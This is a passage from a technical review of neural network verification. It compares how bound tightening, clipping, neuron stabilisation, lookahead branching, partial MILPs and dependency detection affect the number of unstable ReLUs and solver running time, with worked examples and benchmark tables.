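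Tightening with linear programs reduced the average width of the bounds to 0.54 of the width of the interval bounds and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On the instances that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, the ratio of the new solving time to the old had a geometric mean of 0.57. The net saving is smaller if these times exclude the time spent solving the linear programs.

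Yet Gurobi solved 912 instances within the 300-second limit with the tighter bounds and 911 without them. A 43% reduction in solving time brings an instance under the limit only if it would otherwise have taken between 300 and about 526 seconds. Few instances seem to have been in that range, and the other unsolved ones were presumably much harder.

Plate and colleagues plot the results in two panels with one point per network. One panel compares the share of stable neurons before and after tightening, and the other compares running time before and after. Most of the effect is visible in both, but neither panel plots stability against time, so readers cannot tell from them whether the networks that gained the most stable neurons also sped up the most.

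Other rows of their results allow a rougher comparison. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, so the network's function stays the same, whereas ℓ₁-regularisation changes it.

| Change | Width of bounds (ratio) | Stable share (points) | Time (ratio) | Instances solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 0.54 | +5.5 | 0.57 | 911 / 912 of 1,080 |
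| Rescaling | 0.39 | 0 | 0.94 | 303 / 307 of 360 |
| Rescaling and linear programs | 0.16 | +7.2 | 0.47 | 303 / 299 of 360 |
| ℓ₁ penalty, weight 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 | +21.3 | 0.28 | 151 / 287 of 360 |
| ℓ₁ penalty, weight 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 | +14.6 | 0.21 | 151 / 326 of 360 |
| ℓ₁ penalty, weight 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | +12.2 | 0.11 | 151 / 352 of 360 |

Rescaling narrowed the bounds more than the linear programs did but reduced the time by only 6%, because it changes the units in which the solver measures a neuron. If a pre-activation and both its bounds shrink by half, the triangle has the same shape and the next layer receives the same values as before, so the relaxation is no tighter and just as many neurons are unstable. Narrower bounds help only if they are narrower relative to the values the neuron can take.

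As the ℓ₁ penalty grew from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the gain in stable neurons fell from 21 to 12 points, but the running time also fell, from 0.28 to 0.11 of the original. The penalties produced different networks, so other properties changed too. Still, the stable share alone would have predicted a rise in relative running time.

### Two effects of a tighter bound

When tightening moves a bound past zero, the ReLU becomes stable and no longer needs a binary variable. When a bound moves closer to zero without reaching it, the ReLU stays unstable, but its relaxation becomes more accurate. For a neuron with bounds of −2 and 2, the relaxation's largest error is 1. Raising the lower bound to −0.5 reduces that error to 0.4. Doing this for every neuron in a network would leave U the same, but the root bound could improve greatly.

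Tightening nearly always stabilises some neurons and narrows the bounds of others at the same time. A method that solves a linear program to stabilise one neuron also narrows the bounds of its neighbours, and stabilising a neuron makes the relaxation exact at that neuron, which tightens the bounds in later layers. Comparing running times before and after tightening measures the combined effect. The unstable count changes only when a neuron's bound crosses zero, so the whole saving cannot be attributed to a lower count.

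The size of the saving also fits poorly with the number of unstable neurons alone. In a network with five layers of 50 ordinary ReLUs, a gain of 5.5 points removes about 14 binary variables. This divides the worst-case number of phase combinations by more than 16,000, but the typical saving was 43%.

Two further runs on the same instances would separate the effect of having fewer unstable neurons from the effect of tighter bounds on those that remain. In the first, the solver would fix the variables of the newly stable neurons but keep the old bounds everywhere else. In the second, it would receive the tighter bounds only for the neurons that stay unstable. None of the three tightening studies reports such runs.

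Lastruccio and colleagues pruned networks by removing small weights or whole neurons, retrained them, and measured how the MILPs changed. Solving became one to four orders of magnitude faster, which they attribute to smaller problems, fewer binary variables and tighter bounds. They also prove that setting weights to zero while keeping the others fixed never widens the interval bounds. But problem size, binary variable count and bound tightness generally improved together as they removed more weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the speed-up.

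### Deleting stable neurons

Making a neuron stable also lets the verifier work with a smaller network, as in the network reduction of Zhong and colleagues. The reduction keeps the unstable neurons, so any speed-up does not come from having fewer phases to decide.

The method deletes stably inactive neurons and merges stably active ones into a smaller group. In Zhong and colleagues' example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed a layer of five ReLUs, which feeds two outputs. CROWN proves that one ReLU is always inactive and three are always active. The three active ReLUs contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second. Two neurons can compute these sums, so the layer shrinks from five ReLUs to three.

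The sum x₁ − x₂ + 1 can be as low as −1, and a ReLU would set any negative value to zero. The method therefore raises the constant to 2 so that the neuron is always active, then subtracts 1 in the next layer.

In general, the method replaces all the stably active neurons in a layer with as many neurons as the next layer has. It works backwards from the last hidden layer, which feeds an output layer that often has only ten neurons, so each layer merges into one that is already small. On 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average and 95 times smaller in the best case.

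Running time fell by much less than network size. α,β-CROWN ran 1.12 times faster on the fully connected network, which shrank by a factor of 1.55, and 2.52 times faster on the largest network, which shrank by a factor of about 40. With a limit of 300 seconds, it proved 346 of 359 properties on the reduced networks and 335 on the originals. On the reduced networks, VeriNet proved 25.9% more properties and ran 1.65 times faster. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier whose computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of neurons, proved 60.6% more. Part of PRIMA's gain came from two large networks on which it had timed out on every property before the reduction.

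The method can use only bounds that hold over the whole input region. After a verifier splits the problem, many more neurons may be stable in one branch, but deleting them from the original network would make the results for the other branch wrong.

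## Tightening bounds during the search

The bounds computed before the search cover the whole input region. Each split adds a constraint on the inputs, so a subproblem covers a smaller region and its bounds can be tighter. Fixing one neuron's phase can therefore fix the phases of others, reducing the number of unstable neurons by more than one.

Once the search starts, each subproblem has its own count of unstable neurons. In the four-neuron network, the triangle relaxation leaves a, b and d unstable at the root. If the verifier fixes a as inactive, A is 0 and B is at most 2, so the lower bound on d = 2.5 − A − B rises from −0.5 to 0.5. This makes d stable without a split, and the count in this branch falls from three to one. In the branch where a is active, the relaxation still allows A + B = 3, so d stays unstable and the count falls only to two.

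### Why fast verifiers keep the root bounds

A bound that holds over a region also holds over every part of it, so a verifier can reuse the root bounds in all subproblems. Most fast verifiers do this because hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, which makes updating all their bounds slow. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons in total. Repeating the full bound propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, so a verifier that handled subproblems one at a time would finish only 20 in 200 seconds.

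Fast verifiers instead recompute only the output bound after each split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that plain bound propagation cannot use the condition a split imposes, because it bounds each neuron independently. β-CROWN includes the condition through a multiplier β. Suppose a branch requires z ≤ 0, and let f be the output. For any β ≥ 0, the term βz is never positive in that branch, so any lower bound on f + βz is also a lower bound on f. The verifier can therefore adjust β together with the slopes α to tighten the bound.

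Other verifiers tighten the bounds of hidden neurons after each split, which *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes as a way to limit the growth of the search tree. These verifiers examine fewer subproblems but spend longer on each.

### Turning splits into constraints on the input

Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues presented in December 2025 and added to α,β-CROWN, tightens hidden neurons' bounds without repeating the full propagation. It reuses the lower and upper bounds, linear in the inputs, that bound propagation has already computed for every neuron. If a branch requires a neuron's pre-activation to be at most zero, its linear lower bound must also be at most zero, and if the branch requires it to be at least zero, its linear upper bound must be at least zero.

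In the four-neuron network, the lower bound on d is 0.5 − x₁, so the branch d ≤ 0 can contain only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5. This split in the second layer therefore gives a linear constraint on the input.

An output bound that fails to prove the property can still constrain the inputs to check. For the property C + D − 1 > 0, propagation with a slope of 0 for D gives an output of at least 0.5 − x₁. The property holds wherever this bound is positive, so the verifier needs to check only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5. There, a and b each lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The triangle relaxation now limits A + B to 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. C is then at least 1.1 and the output is at least 0.1, so the property holds.

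This proves the property without any split, whereas the search with root bounds needed five nodes. Neurons a and b are still unstable, but the proof works because the largest error in each of their relaxations has fallen from 1 to 0.4.

Clip-and-Verify uses output constraints when the verifier splits the input region and split constraints when it splits neuron phases. It applies them in two ways, which Zhou and colleagues call complete clipping and relaxed clipping.

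### Complete clipping

Complete clipping tightens the bounds of individual neurons. Let p·x + q be a neuron's linear lower limit, where x is the list of inputs, and let g·x + h ≤ 0 be the constraint. The input box has centre m and half-widths r. If some input in the box meets the constraint, the smallest value of p·x + q among such inputs is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

(p + βg)·m − Σⱼ |pⱼ + βgⱼ| rⱼ + q + βh.

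The multiplier β has the same role as in β-CROWN. The value of this formula is piecewise linear in β, rising to a maximum and then falling. Its slope changes only where pⱼ + βgⱼ = 0 for some input j, so the verifier can find the maximum by sorting these breakpoints and checking only them and β = 0.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The hidden neurons are

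v = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and w = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

and the property is that ReLU(v) − ReLU(w) is never negative. At the root, v lies in [−2, 22] and w in [−13, 5], so both are unstable. Now take the branch v ≤ 0, where the output is −ReLU(w). If the verifier keeps the root bounds on w, the best multiplier for the split gives an output bound of about −2.8, and the verifier has to split w as well.

To get a new upper bound on w, complete clipping computes a lower bound on −w = −5x₁ + x₂ + 7, so p = (−5, 1) and q = 7. The other coefficients are g = (1, −7) and h = 6. The box has centre (0.5, −0.5) and half-widths of 1.5. The breakpoints are β = 1/7 and β = 5.

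| β | Lower bound on −w | Upper bound on w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 1/7 | −1.86 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 |

The best choice is β = 5, which proves that w is at most −3. This bound is exact, because w equals −3 at the input (1, 1), where v is 0. Therefore w is inactive throughout the branch, so the output is zero and the branch needs no further split. The property is false in the other branch, where the output at (2, 1) is −1, so the example shows only how clipping settles one branch.

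For a subproblem deep in the tree, which has many constraints, complete clipping improves one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. The resulting bound is always valid but may not be the best one. On a hard ACAS Xu instance, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU and had a mean error of 0.00085. Gurobi, limited to ten steps of its linear-program solver, took 2.47 seconds and had a mean error of 0.0007.

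### Relaxed clipping

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box instead of tightening each neuron's bounds. For each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to meet, then computes the values this input can still take. In the example, v ≤ 0 requires x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6, so x₁ is at most 1 because x₂ is at most 1. The constraint also requires x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 6)/7, so x₂ is at least 5/7 because x₁ is at least −1.

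The verifier then evaluates every neuron's stored linear limits on the smaller box. The upper bound on w becomes about −2.7, slightly looser than −3 but still enough to make w stable. The split requires v to be at most 0, but the upper bound on v falls only from 22 to 2 because the box still contains points, such as (1, 5/7), that violate this constraint.

The method uses the same shrunken box for every neuron. Re-evaluating the stored limits takes 0.3 seconds on the network where full propagation takes 10 seconds per subproblem. The method works less well with many inputs. Suppose 100 inputs each lie between −1 and 1 and their sum must be at most zero. Any one input can still be 1 if the others compensate, so the box does not shrink, even though the constraint removes half of it. Complete clipping avoids this loss by using the constraint directly, but it needs memory in proportion to the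 number of subproblems, neurons and constraints it handles together.

### What clipping saved

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods in α,β-CROWN. The largest reduction, 96%, came on LSNC, a benchmark of neural network controllers. The verifier split the input region in all three benchmarks in the table below. The times are totals over the verified instances. NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems.

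| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems (millions) | Time (s) | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | None | 142.3 | 115 | 40 |
| LSNC | Relaxed | 92.4 | 99 | 40 |
| LSNC | Complete | 5.3 | 84 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | None | 7.2 | 281 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 3.1 | 151 | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1.5 | 169 | 139 |
| NN4Sys | None | 4.4 | 1,581 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | Relaxed | 2.7 | 1,194 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | Complete | 2.1 | 2,846 | 194 |

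On LSNC, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but total time by only 27%, because the average subproblem took about 20 times as long. On NN4Sys, it halved the number of subproblems but increased total time by 80%.

The time saved mattered more on harder problems. On a task that required proving that a simulated drone's controller was stable, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours, and with complete clipping in 22. On a larger version of the task, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

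The verifier split neuron phases for the networks in the next table. Each cell gives β-CROWN alone, then with clipping. The last two columns are averages per verified instance. CNN-A refers to small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Verified (%) | Subproblems | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 / 45.5 | 12,621 / 1,037 | 5.26 / 1.35 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 / 46.5 | 2,066 / 299 | 1.25 / 0.62 |
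| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 / 51.0 | 482 / 150 | 1.05 / 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 / 63.0 | 1,536 / 153 | 8.15 / 6.59 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 / 70.0 | 831 / 188 | 8.65 / 9.48 |

In the CNN-A rows, clipping reduced subproblems by 69% to 92% and time by 20% to 74%, with no change in the verified share. The comparison is less direct in the other two rows, because the averages with clipping include harder instances that β-CROWN alone could not verify.

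Across four competition benchmarks, clipping raised the number of properties verified by β-CROWN from 334 to 351. It raised the number verified by BICCOS, which also learns combinations of phases that cannot occur, from 347 to 366. Attacks had found no counterexamples for 426 of the properties, so at least 60 remained undecided.

An ablation on another CNN-A network shows why tightening every neuron is not worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues scored each unstable neuron by the height of its triangle relaxation and its estimated effect on the output, then tightened only the highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

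| Neurons tightened per layer | Verified | Subproblems | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
| All unstable | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

Tightening the bounds of all the neurons gave the smallest search but took nearly twice as long as tightening none. On Tiny ImageNet, tightening the 20 highest-scoring neurons per layer took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 18.1 seconds for 20 chosen at random.

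Zhou and colleagues report that clipping improved intermediate bounds about 471 million times on one ACAS Xu instance, but they do not report how many neurons it stabilised by moving a bound across zero. The results therefore do not show how much of the gain comes from having fewer unstable neurons.

### VeriStable

VeriStable, the verifier from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, looks directly for neurons that become stable after the search has fixed some phases. It extends NeuralSAT, which uses a search method from solvers for logical formulas. Both verifiers fix phases, derive the consequences, and record phase combinations that lead to contradictions so that the search does not repeat them.

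At selected points in the search, VeriStable runs an additional step:

1. It builds a MILP from the network, the property and the phases fixed so far.
2. It ranks the neurons whose phases are still open, favouring those with a bound close to zero, because a small improvement can settle them.
3. It takes the top k neurons, 64 in the experiments, and processes them in parallel.
4. For each neuron, it uses Gurobi to tighten the bound closer to zero. If that does not settle the phase, it tightens the other bound.

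The MILP becomes easier as the search fixes more phases. If Gurobi cannot solve it, VeriStable continues the search anyway.

VeriStable's developers wanted problems that need a long search. From one MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, they generated 38 networks of different shapes and combined each with 16 robustness properties. They removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB solved within 200 seconds, which left 90. They tested each part of VeriStable on the 51 that at least one verifier could prove. The average times count a timeout as 900 seconds.

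| Configuration | Solved (of 51) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Restarts begin the search with a different order of splits but keep the recorded contradictions. Stabilisation alone solved two more problems than NeuralSAT, but it added 24 when combined with parallel search. The developers explain that stable neurons make the tree narrower, so a parallel search covers a larger part of it at each step. The "12-fold" improvement they report refers to the number of solved problems, which rose from 4 to 48, not to running time.

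On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 40 problems and MN-BaB solved 20. The comparison favours VeriStable because the developers had removed the problems that those two verifiers solved quickly. On the four standard competition benchmarks, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

The developers also measured how many neurons the extra step stabilised. The average per call was low but varied widely, and most of the stabilisation happened early in the search. A neuron that becomes stable near the root stays stable in every subproblem below it, so stabilising a few neurons early can remove a large part of the tree. The step took a substantial share of the running time. It also narrows the bounds of neurons that it fails to stabilise, so the gain in solved problems combines both effects, as it does with clipping.

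### Choosing splits that settle other neurons

A verifier can also choose its splits according to how many neurons they settle. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulated splits on a few candidate neurons before committing to one. In Marabou, they gave each candidate a score of mn/(m + n + 1), where m and n are the numbers of neurons it settled in the two branches. A split that settles five neurons in each branch scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8.

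For the same average number of neurons fixed per branch, the search tree is smaller when each split fixes similar numbers in both branches. Suppose 60 neurons are unstable and the verifier has to fix all their phases. If every split fixes five other neurons in each branch, the number of unstable neurons falls by six each time and the tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. If every split fixes nine others in one branch and one in the other, the average fall is the same, but the tree has 7,168 leaves.

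With this scoring on the top five levels of the tree, Marabou solved 47 problems instead of 30 from a benchmark that defines its regions by patterns of neuron phases. On three of the four sizes of MNIST network, it solved five to nine more problems out of 500, and on the fourth it solved one fewer. Lookahead also sped up α,β-CROWN by 15% to 24% on instances that needed a search, but the score in that case measured how much the bounds improved instead of how many neurons became stable.

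Simulated splits can also show that a neuron is stable over the whole region. Every input belongs to one of the branches, so the lowest of a neuron's lower bounds across all branches is a valid lower bound for the region. In the four-neuron network, splitting on a and then b shows that d is at least 0.5 in every branch, so d is active over the whole square.

Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN because CROWN's bounds can become looser when the bounds before them become tighter. For example, ReLU(z) − z is never negative. If z lies in [−2, 3], CROWN uses the line ReLU(z) ≥ z and gets the exact lower bound of 0. If z lies in [−2, 1.5], it switches to the line ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and gets −1.5. The new bound is looser but still valid, and a verifier can keep whichever bound is tighter. Davis and Wu (2026) prove in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* that settling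 neurons this way is safe with any valid bounding method, and they use it in both verifiers.

One method fixes each unstable neuron in one phase and then the other, runs a quick bounding pass each time, and records which phases of other neurons follow. If one phase leaves no possible counterexample, the neuron must be in the other phase. The verifier stores these implications and uses them to discard subproblems before computing their bounds. It repeats the procedure when it has fixed the phases of more neurons for the whole problem.

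In Marabou, the method raised the number of proved properties from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu and from 102 to 137 on MNIST. In α,β-CROWN, which already solved most of the problems, it raised the total over four image benchmarks from 405 to 414. The average number of subproblems fell by 35% to 71% on three of these benchmarks. It rose by 5% on Tiny ImageNet, where the verifier proved four more properties.

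### The root count and the rate of decline

An instance with more unstable neurons at the root can need a smaller search tree than one with fewer. An instance with 60 unstable neurons needs at most 1,024 leaves if each split stabilizes five other neurons in both branches. An instance with 20 may need up to 1,048,576 leaves if its splits stabilize no others.

The experiments with VeriStable and Clip-and-Verify support the view that the decline in unstable neurons during the search affects verification cost. Both compare verifiers on the same networks and properties, so a difference in the original network's unstable neuron count cannot explain the gains from extra tightening. Because the experiments compare techniques rather than instances, they do not show whether instances whose counts fall quickly finish earlier than others.

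The decline in the number of unstable neurons is also an incomplete measure of progress. A verifier can discard a subproblem with many unstable neurons if their relaxations are accurate enough, as the four-neuron example with two unstable neurons showed. Reducing the count faster can take more time than it saves, as tightening every neuron did on the CNN-A network. In the lookahead experiments, settling neurons for the whole region saved Marabou about 33 seconds per solved instance on NN4Sys but did not change the number of problems solved on the activation-pattern benchmark.

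The root count is useful for forecasting because it is available before the search starts. The rate of decline can normally be measured only during the search, but Davis and Wu's probing pass gives an early estimate by recording how many other phases are forced when each neuron's phase is fixed. This pass took between 0.2% and 6% of the total time on the α,β-CROWN benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues' timeout models used the unstable count only as a fixed feature. Adding the number of implications at the root and the number of neurons still unstable in the open subproblems would test whether the decline predicts running time better than the fixed count does.

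## Solving exactly for only some of the unstable neurons

Clip-and-Verify did better by tightening 20 well-chosen neurons per layer than by tightening all of them. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* applies the same idea to binary variables. Its verifier, Hybrid MILP, gives them to a small selection of unstable neurons and relaxes the rest. If this comes close to the result of a full MILP, most unstable neurons have little effect on the answer, and a count that treats them all alike is a crude measure of the work verification will take.

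### A MILP with a few binary variables

A partial MILP keeps the binary variables of K unstable neurons and uses the triangle relaxation for the others. Its bounds are valid but may be looser than those of a full MILP. In the worst case, the solver must solve 2^K linear programs instead of 2^U, where U is the total number of unstable neurons.

Hybrid MILP has three steps:

1. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 seconds on larger networks, to settle the easy instances.
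2. For the remaining instances, it goes through the network layer by layer and bounds each neuron with its own partial MILP, using the bounds it already has for earlier layers.
3. It bounds the outputs in the same way and checks whether the property follows.

This replaces one large search with thousands of small ones, and the verifier can solve all the problems in a layer in parallel. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, each problem in the second layer has 48 binary variables, compared with 21 to 24 in the third and 6 to 9 in the fifth.

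The developers tested how the number of binary variables affects the result by bounding the third layer of this network for one MNIST image. They assigned binary variables to neurons in order of the score explained below.

| Neurons with binary variables | Mean width of bounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 |
| 24 | 1.08 | 70.8 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373.1 |
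| 116 (all) | 0.90 | 3,300 |

With 24 binary variables, the solver achieved 79% of the possible narrowing in 2% of the time. Going from 20 to 29 neurons made the run nine times longer, and adding the other 87, which were less influential, made it about nine times longer again. These two factors are comparable only if Gurobi ran the largest problem to the end.

### Scoring neurons at the relaxed solution

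To choose the neurons, the verifier first solves one linear program with every unstable neuron relaxed. The solution gives each neuron a pre-activation and a relaxed output, which may differ from the true ReLU output. For a neuron that feeds directly into the target, the solution-aware score is its weight times the difference between the two outputs.

In the four-neuron network, finding the lower bound on d = 2.5 − A − B means maximizing A + B. The linear program's maximum is 3, reached for instance at the input (1, 1), where a = 2, b = 0, A = 2 and B = 1. A is correct there, so a scores 0, but B should be 0, so b scores 1. An earlier partial-MILP method multiplied the size of a neuron's weight by the width of its bounds, which gives both neurons a score of 4.

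The score is an upper limit on how much a binary variable for that neuron alone could improve the bound. A score of zero therefore proves that the neuron would not help on its own, but a positive score does not prove that it would. For example, giving b a binary variable leaves the maximum at 3, because the linear program can move to (1, −1), where B is correct and A is too large by 1. The maximum falls to 2 only when both neurons have binary variables.

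A neuron always scores zero if it feeds directly, with a negative weight, into a target that the solver maximises. This is why Xu and colleagues can leave out binary variables in the last hidden layer.

It also means that the worst case depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose a network has one hidden layer with ten unstable neurons, and the verifier needs both bounds on an output. With five positive and five negative weights, each bound needs five binary variables, so there are at most 32 + 32 = 64 combinations to check. With nine positive weights and one negative, there are at most 512 + 2 = 514. Xu and colleagues prove that an even split gives the lowest worst case. Their verifier, LayerABS, treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last and, unlike a partial MILP, remains exact. Its timeout rate was up to 22% lower than MIPVerify's and up to 40% lower than β-CROWN's.

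### How global scores differ

The Hybrid MILP paper compares its score with two "global" scores adapted from rules that other verifiers use to choose splits. Global scores use only the weights, biases and bounds, so they don't depend on the relaxed solution.

Take a neuron p with bounds of −1 and 1. It feeds a neuron q with weight −2, and q feeds the target with weight −2. The bounds on q are −4 and 4, and the largest relaxation error at p is 0.5. A global score is computed as if an unstable neuron passed on a fixed fraction u/(u − l) of any change, which is one half for q. The score of p is therefore 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.

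Suppose that in the relaxed solution p has a pre-activation of 0 and an output of 0.5. Correcting its output to 0 raises q's pre-activation by 1. The effect on the target depends on q's pre-activation before the correction.

| Pre-activation of q in the relaxed solution | After the correction | Rise in q's output | Solution-aware score of p | Global score of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
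| −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The global score is too high when q stays inactive and can be too low when q is active. Neuron p is unstable with the same bounds in all three rows, but its possible effect on the answer ranges from zero to twice the global estimate.

### Six times fewer binary variables

The developers compared the scores on CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, by measuring the mean width of the bounds in its fourth layer for one image. With four binary variables, the solution-aware score gave bounds as tight as the earlier method did with 24, but the earlier method could select neurons only from the layer just before the target. The global score needed 22 variables to match the bounds that the solution-aware score gave with 10. On a second image, the global score needed about three times as many variables as the solution-aware score.

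The saving in time was smaller than the saving in variables. The developers explain that many neurons chosen by the global score have no effect on the bound but also hardly slow Gurobi down. A problem with many binary variables for such neurons can therefore look much harder than it is.

### What Hybrid MILP left undecided

The main experiment used the first 100 images for each of seven networks. Each cell gives the share of images left undecided, with the mean time per image in brackets. Refined β-CROWN tightens the bounds of early neurons with full MILPs before branch and bound, and could not handle the larger networks.

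| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | – | 10% (402 s) |
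| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | – | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | – | 0% (2 s) |

On the six hard networks, Hybrid MILP left 8% to 15% of images undecided and took 46 to 417 seconds on average. The abstract gives the reduction in undecided instances as up to 40%, meaning percentage points. The largest difference in the table is 46 points, on the 8×200 network.

Refined β-CROWN does about as well on the two five-layer networks, though it takes longer. Much of its gain over plain α,β-CROWN on those networks probably comes from using MILPs to tighten hidden neurons' bounds, regardless of which neurons get the binary variables. The choice of neurons matters more on the eight-layer networks, where full MILPs are too slow to cover every neuron.

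Relaxing neurons makes verification incomplete. A partial MILP can prove a property but cannot refute one, so an image stays undecided if α,β-CROWN has found no counterexample and the partial MILP finds no proof. More time does not help unless the user also allows more binary variables, and giving one to every unstable neuron brings back the 2^U ceiling. Hybrid MILP leaves 8% to 15% of images undecided. α,β-CROWN would eventually decide them, but raising its time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the undecided share by at most five percentage points on any network.

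The last row also fits poorly with using the unstable count to predict cost. The ResNet has the same size and radius as the residual network in the 2019 MILP study, which had 1,906 unstable ReLUs on average. The 5×100 network can have at most 500, yet α,β-CROWN failed to decide half of its images.

### Neurons whose phases depend on each other

The partial MILP shows that some unstable neurons hardly affect the bound. Others affect it but add few cases, because their phases follow from those of other neurons. In 2020, Botoeva and colleagues built a verifier called Venus around such dependencies.

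The four-neuron network contains two of these links, since d must be active whenever a or b is inactive. Venus finds such links between neighbouring layers with a short calculation. Interval arithmetic gives d a lower bound of −1.5, which assumes that A takes its highest value, 2. When a is inactive, A contributes nothing, so the lower bound rises to 0.5. Because this is above zero, d must be active.

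Each of the two dependencies rules out two of the eight phase combinations of a, b and d. They have one of these combinations in common, so together they rule out three and leave five. Venus passes a dependency to the MILP solver as a linear constraint on the binary variables. For the dependency between a and d, the constraint is z_a + z_d ≥ 1, which prevents a and d from both being inactive.

Dependencies can remove far more than this. Suppose ten neurons in one layer have the pre-activations s − 1, s − 2, and so on up to s − 10, where s is a weighted sum of the inputs that ranges from 0 to 11. All ten are truly unstable. But if s − 3 is positive, so are s − 1 and s − 2. The phases therefore depend only on how many of the ten pre-activations are positive, so only 11 of the 1,024 phase combinations are possible. ReluSplitter's added pairs, which always have opposite phases, are a simpler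 case.

If fixing one neuron's phase fixes another's, then putting the second neuron in the opposite phase also fixes the first. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes two neurons with pre-activations 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]. If the first is inactive, x₁ is at most zero, so the second is inactive too. If the second is active, x₁ is at least x₂ and therefore at least zero, so the first is active. This contradicts the paper's statement that splitting the second neuron first does not fix the first in either branch. A verifier detects this second implication only if it uses the split as a constraint on the inputs.

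Most dependencies appear once the search has fixed some phases, so Venus looks for them while the MILP solver runs. This takes time, and Venus was fastest when it looked at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

On 100 MNIST images and a network with two layers of 512 neurons, Venus solved every instance in 5,953 seconds. NSVerify, a plain MILP verifier, solved 95 and took 4.5 times as long. On a CIFAR-10 network, both solved all 100, and Venus was eight times faster. Venus also uses other techniques, so the MNIST ablation is better evidence of the effect of dependencies. Adding dependencies to the plain encoding cut the mean time by 32%, from 38.2 to 25.8 seconds, on images that every configuration solved. With or without dependencies, the plain encoding solved 98 images. A tighter formulation of each ReLU, without dependencies, solved all 100 but reduced the mean only to 36.0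 seconds.

Davis and Wu use a modern form of this idea, collecting implications in current verifiers. Checking the implications directly discarded only 2% to 7% of the subproblems tested in α,β-CROWN and about 1% in Marabou, although discarding one subproblem can remove a large part of the search tree. The implications also shorten the contradictions that a verifier records. If a recorded set of ten phases contains two that cannot occur together, the verifier can store just that pair, which rules out a quarter of all combinations instead of one in 1,024. More than 90% of attempts to shorten a contradiction succeeded in Marabou, compared with 16% to 47% in α,β-CROWN.

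### The same instance with a different order of splits

If unstable neurons were interchangeable, it would not matter which one a verifier splits first. The Hybrid MILP paper tested this by giving Gurobi the same partial MILP for one CIFAR-10 image in every run and changing only the order in which it branched on the binary variables.

With 45 binary variables, Gurobi took 252 seconds using its own order, which adapts to each branch, 251 seconds using the order of the global scores, and 448 seconds using the order of the solution-aware scores. All three runs reached the same bound. With 50 variables, the global order took 253 seconds and the solution-aware order took 759. The solution-aware scores were therefore worse for ordering neurons, although they were better for selecting them. The developers explain that a solution-aware score describes the network near one relaxed solution, which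 lies in only one branch, whereas the global score gives a reasonable order everywhere.

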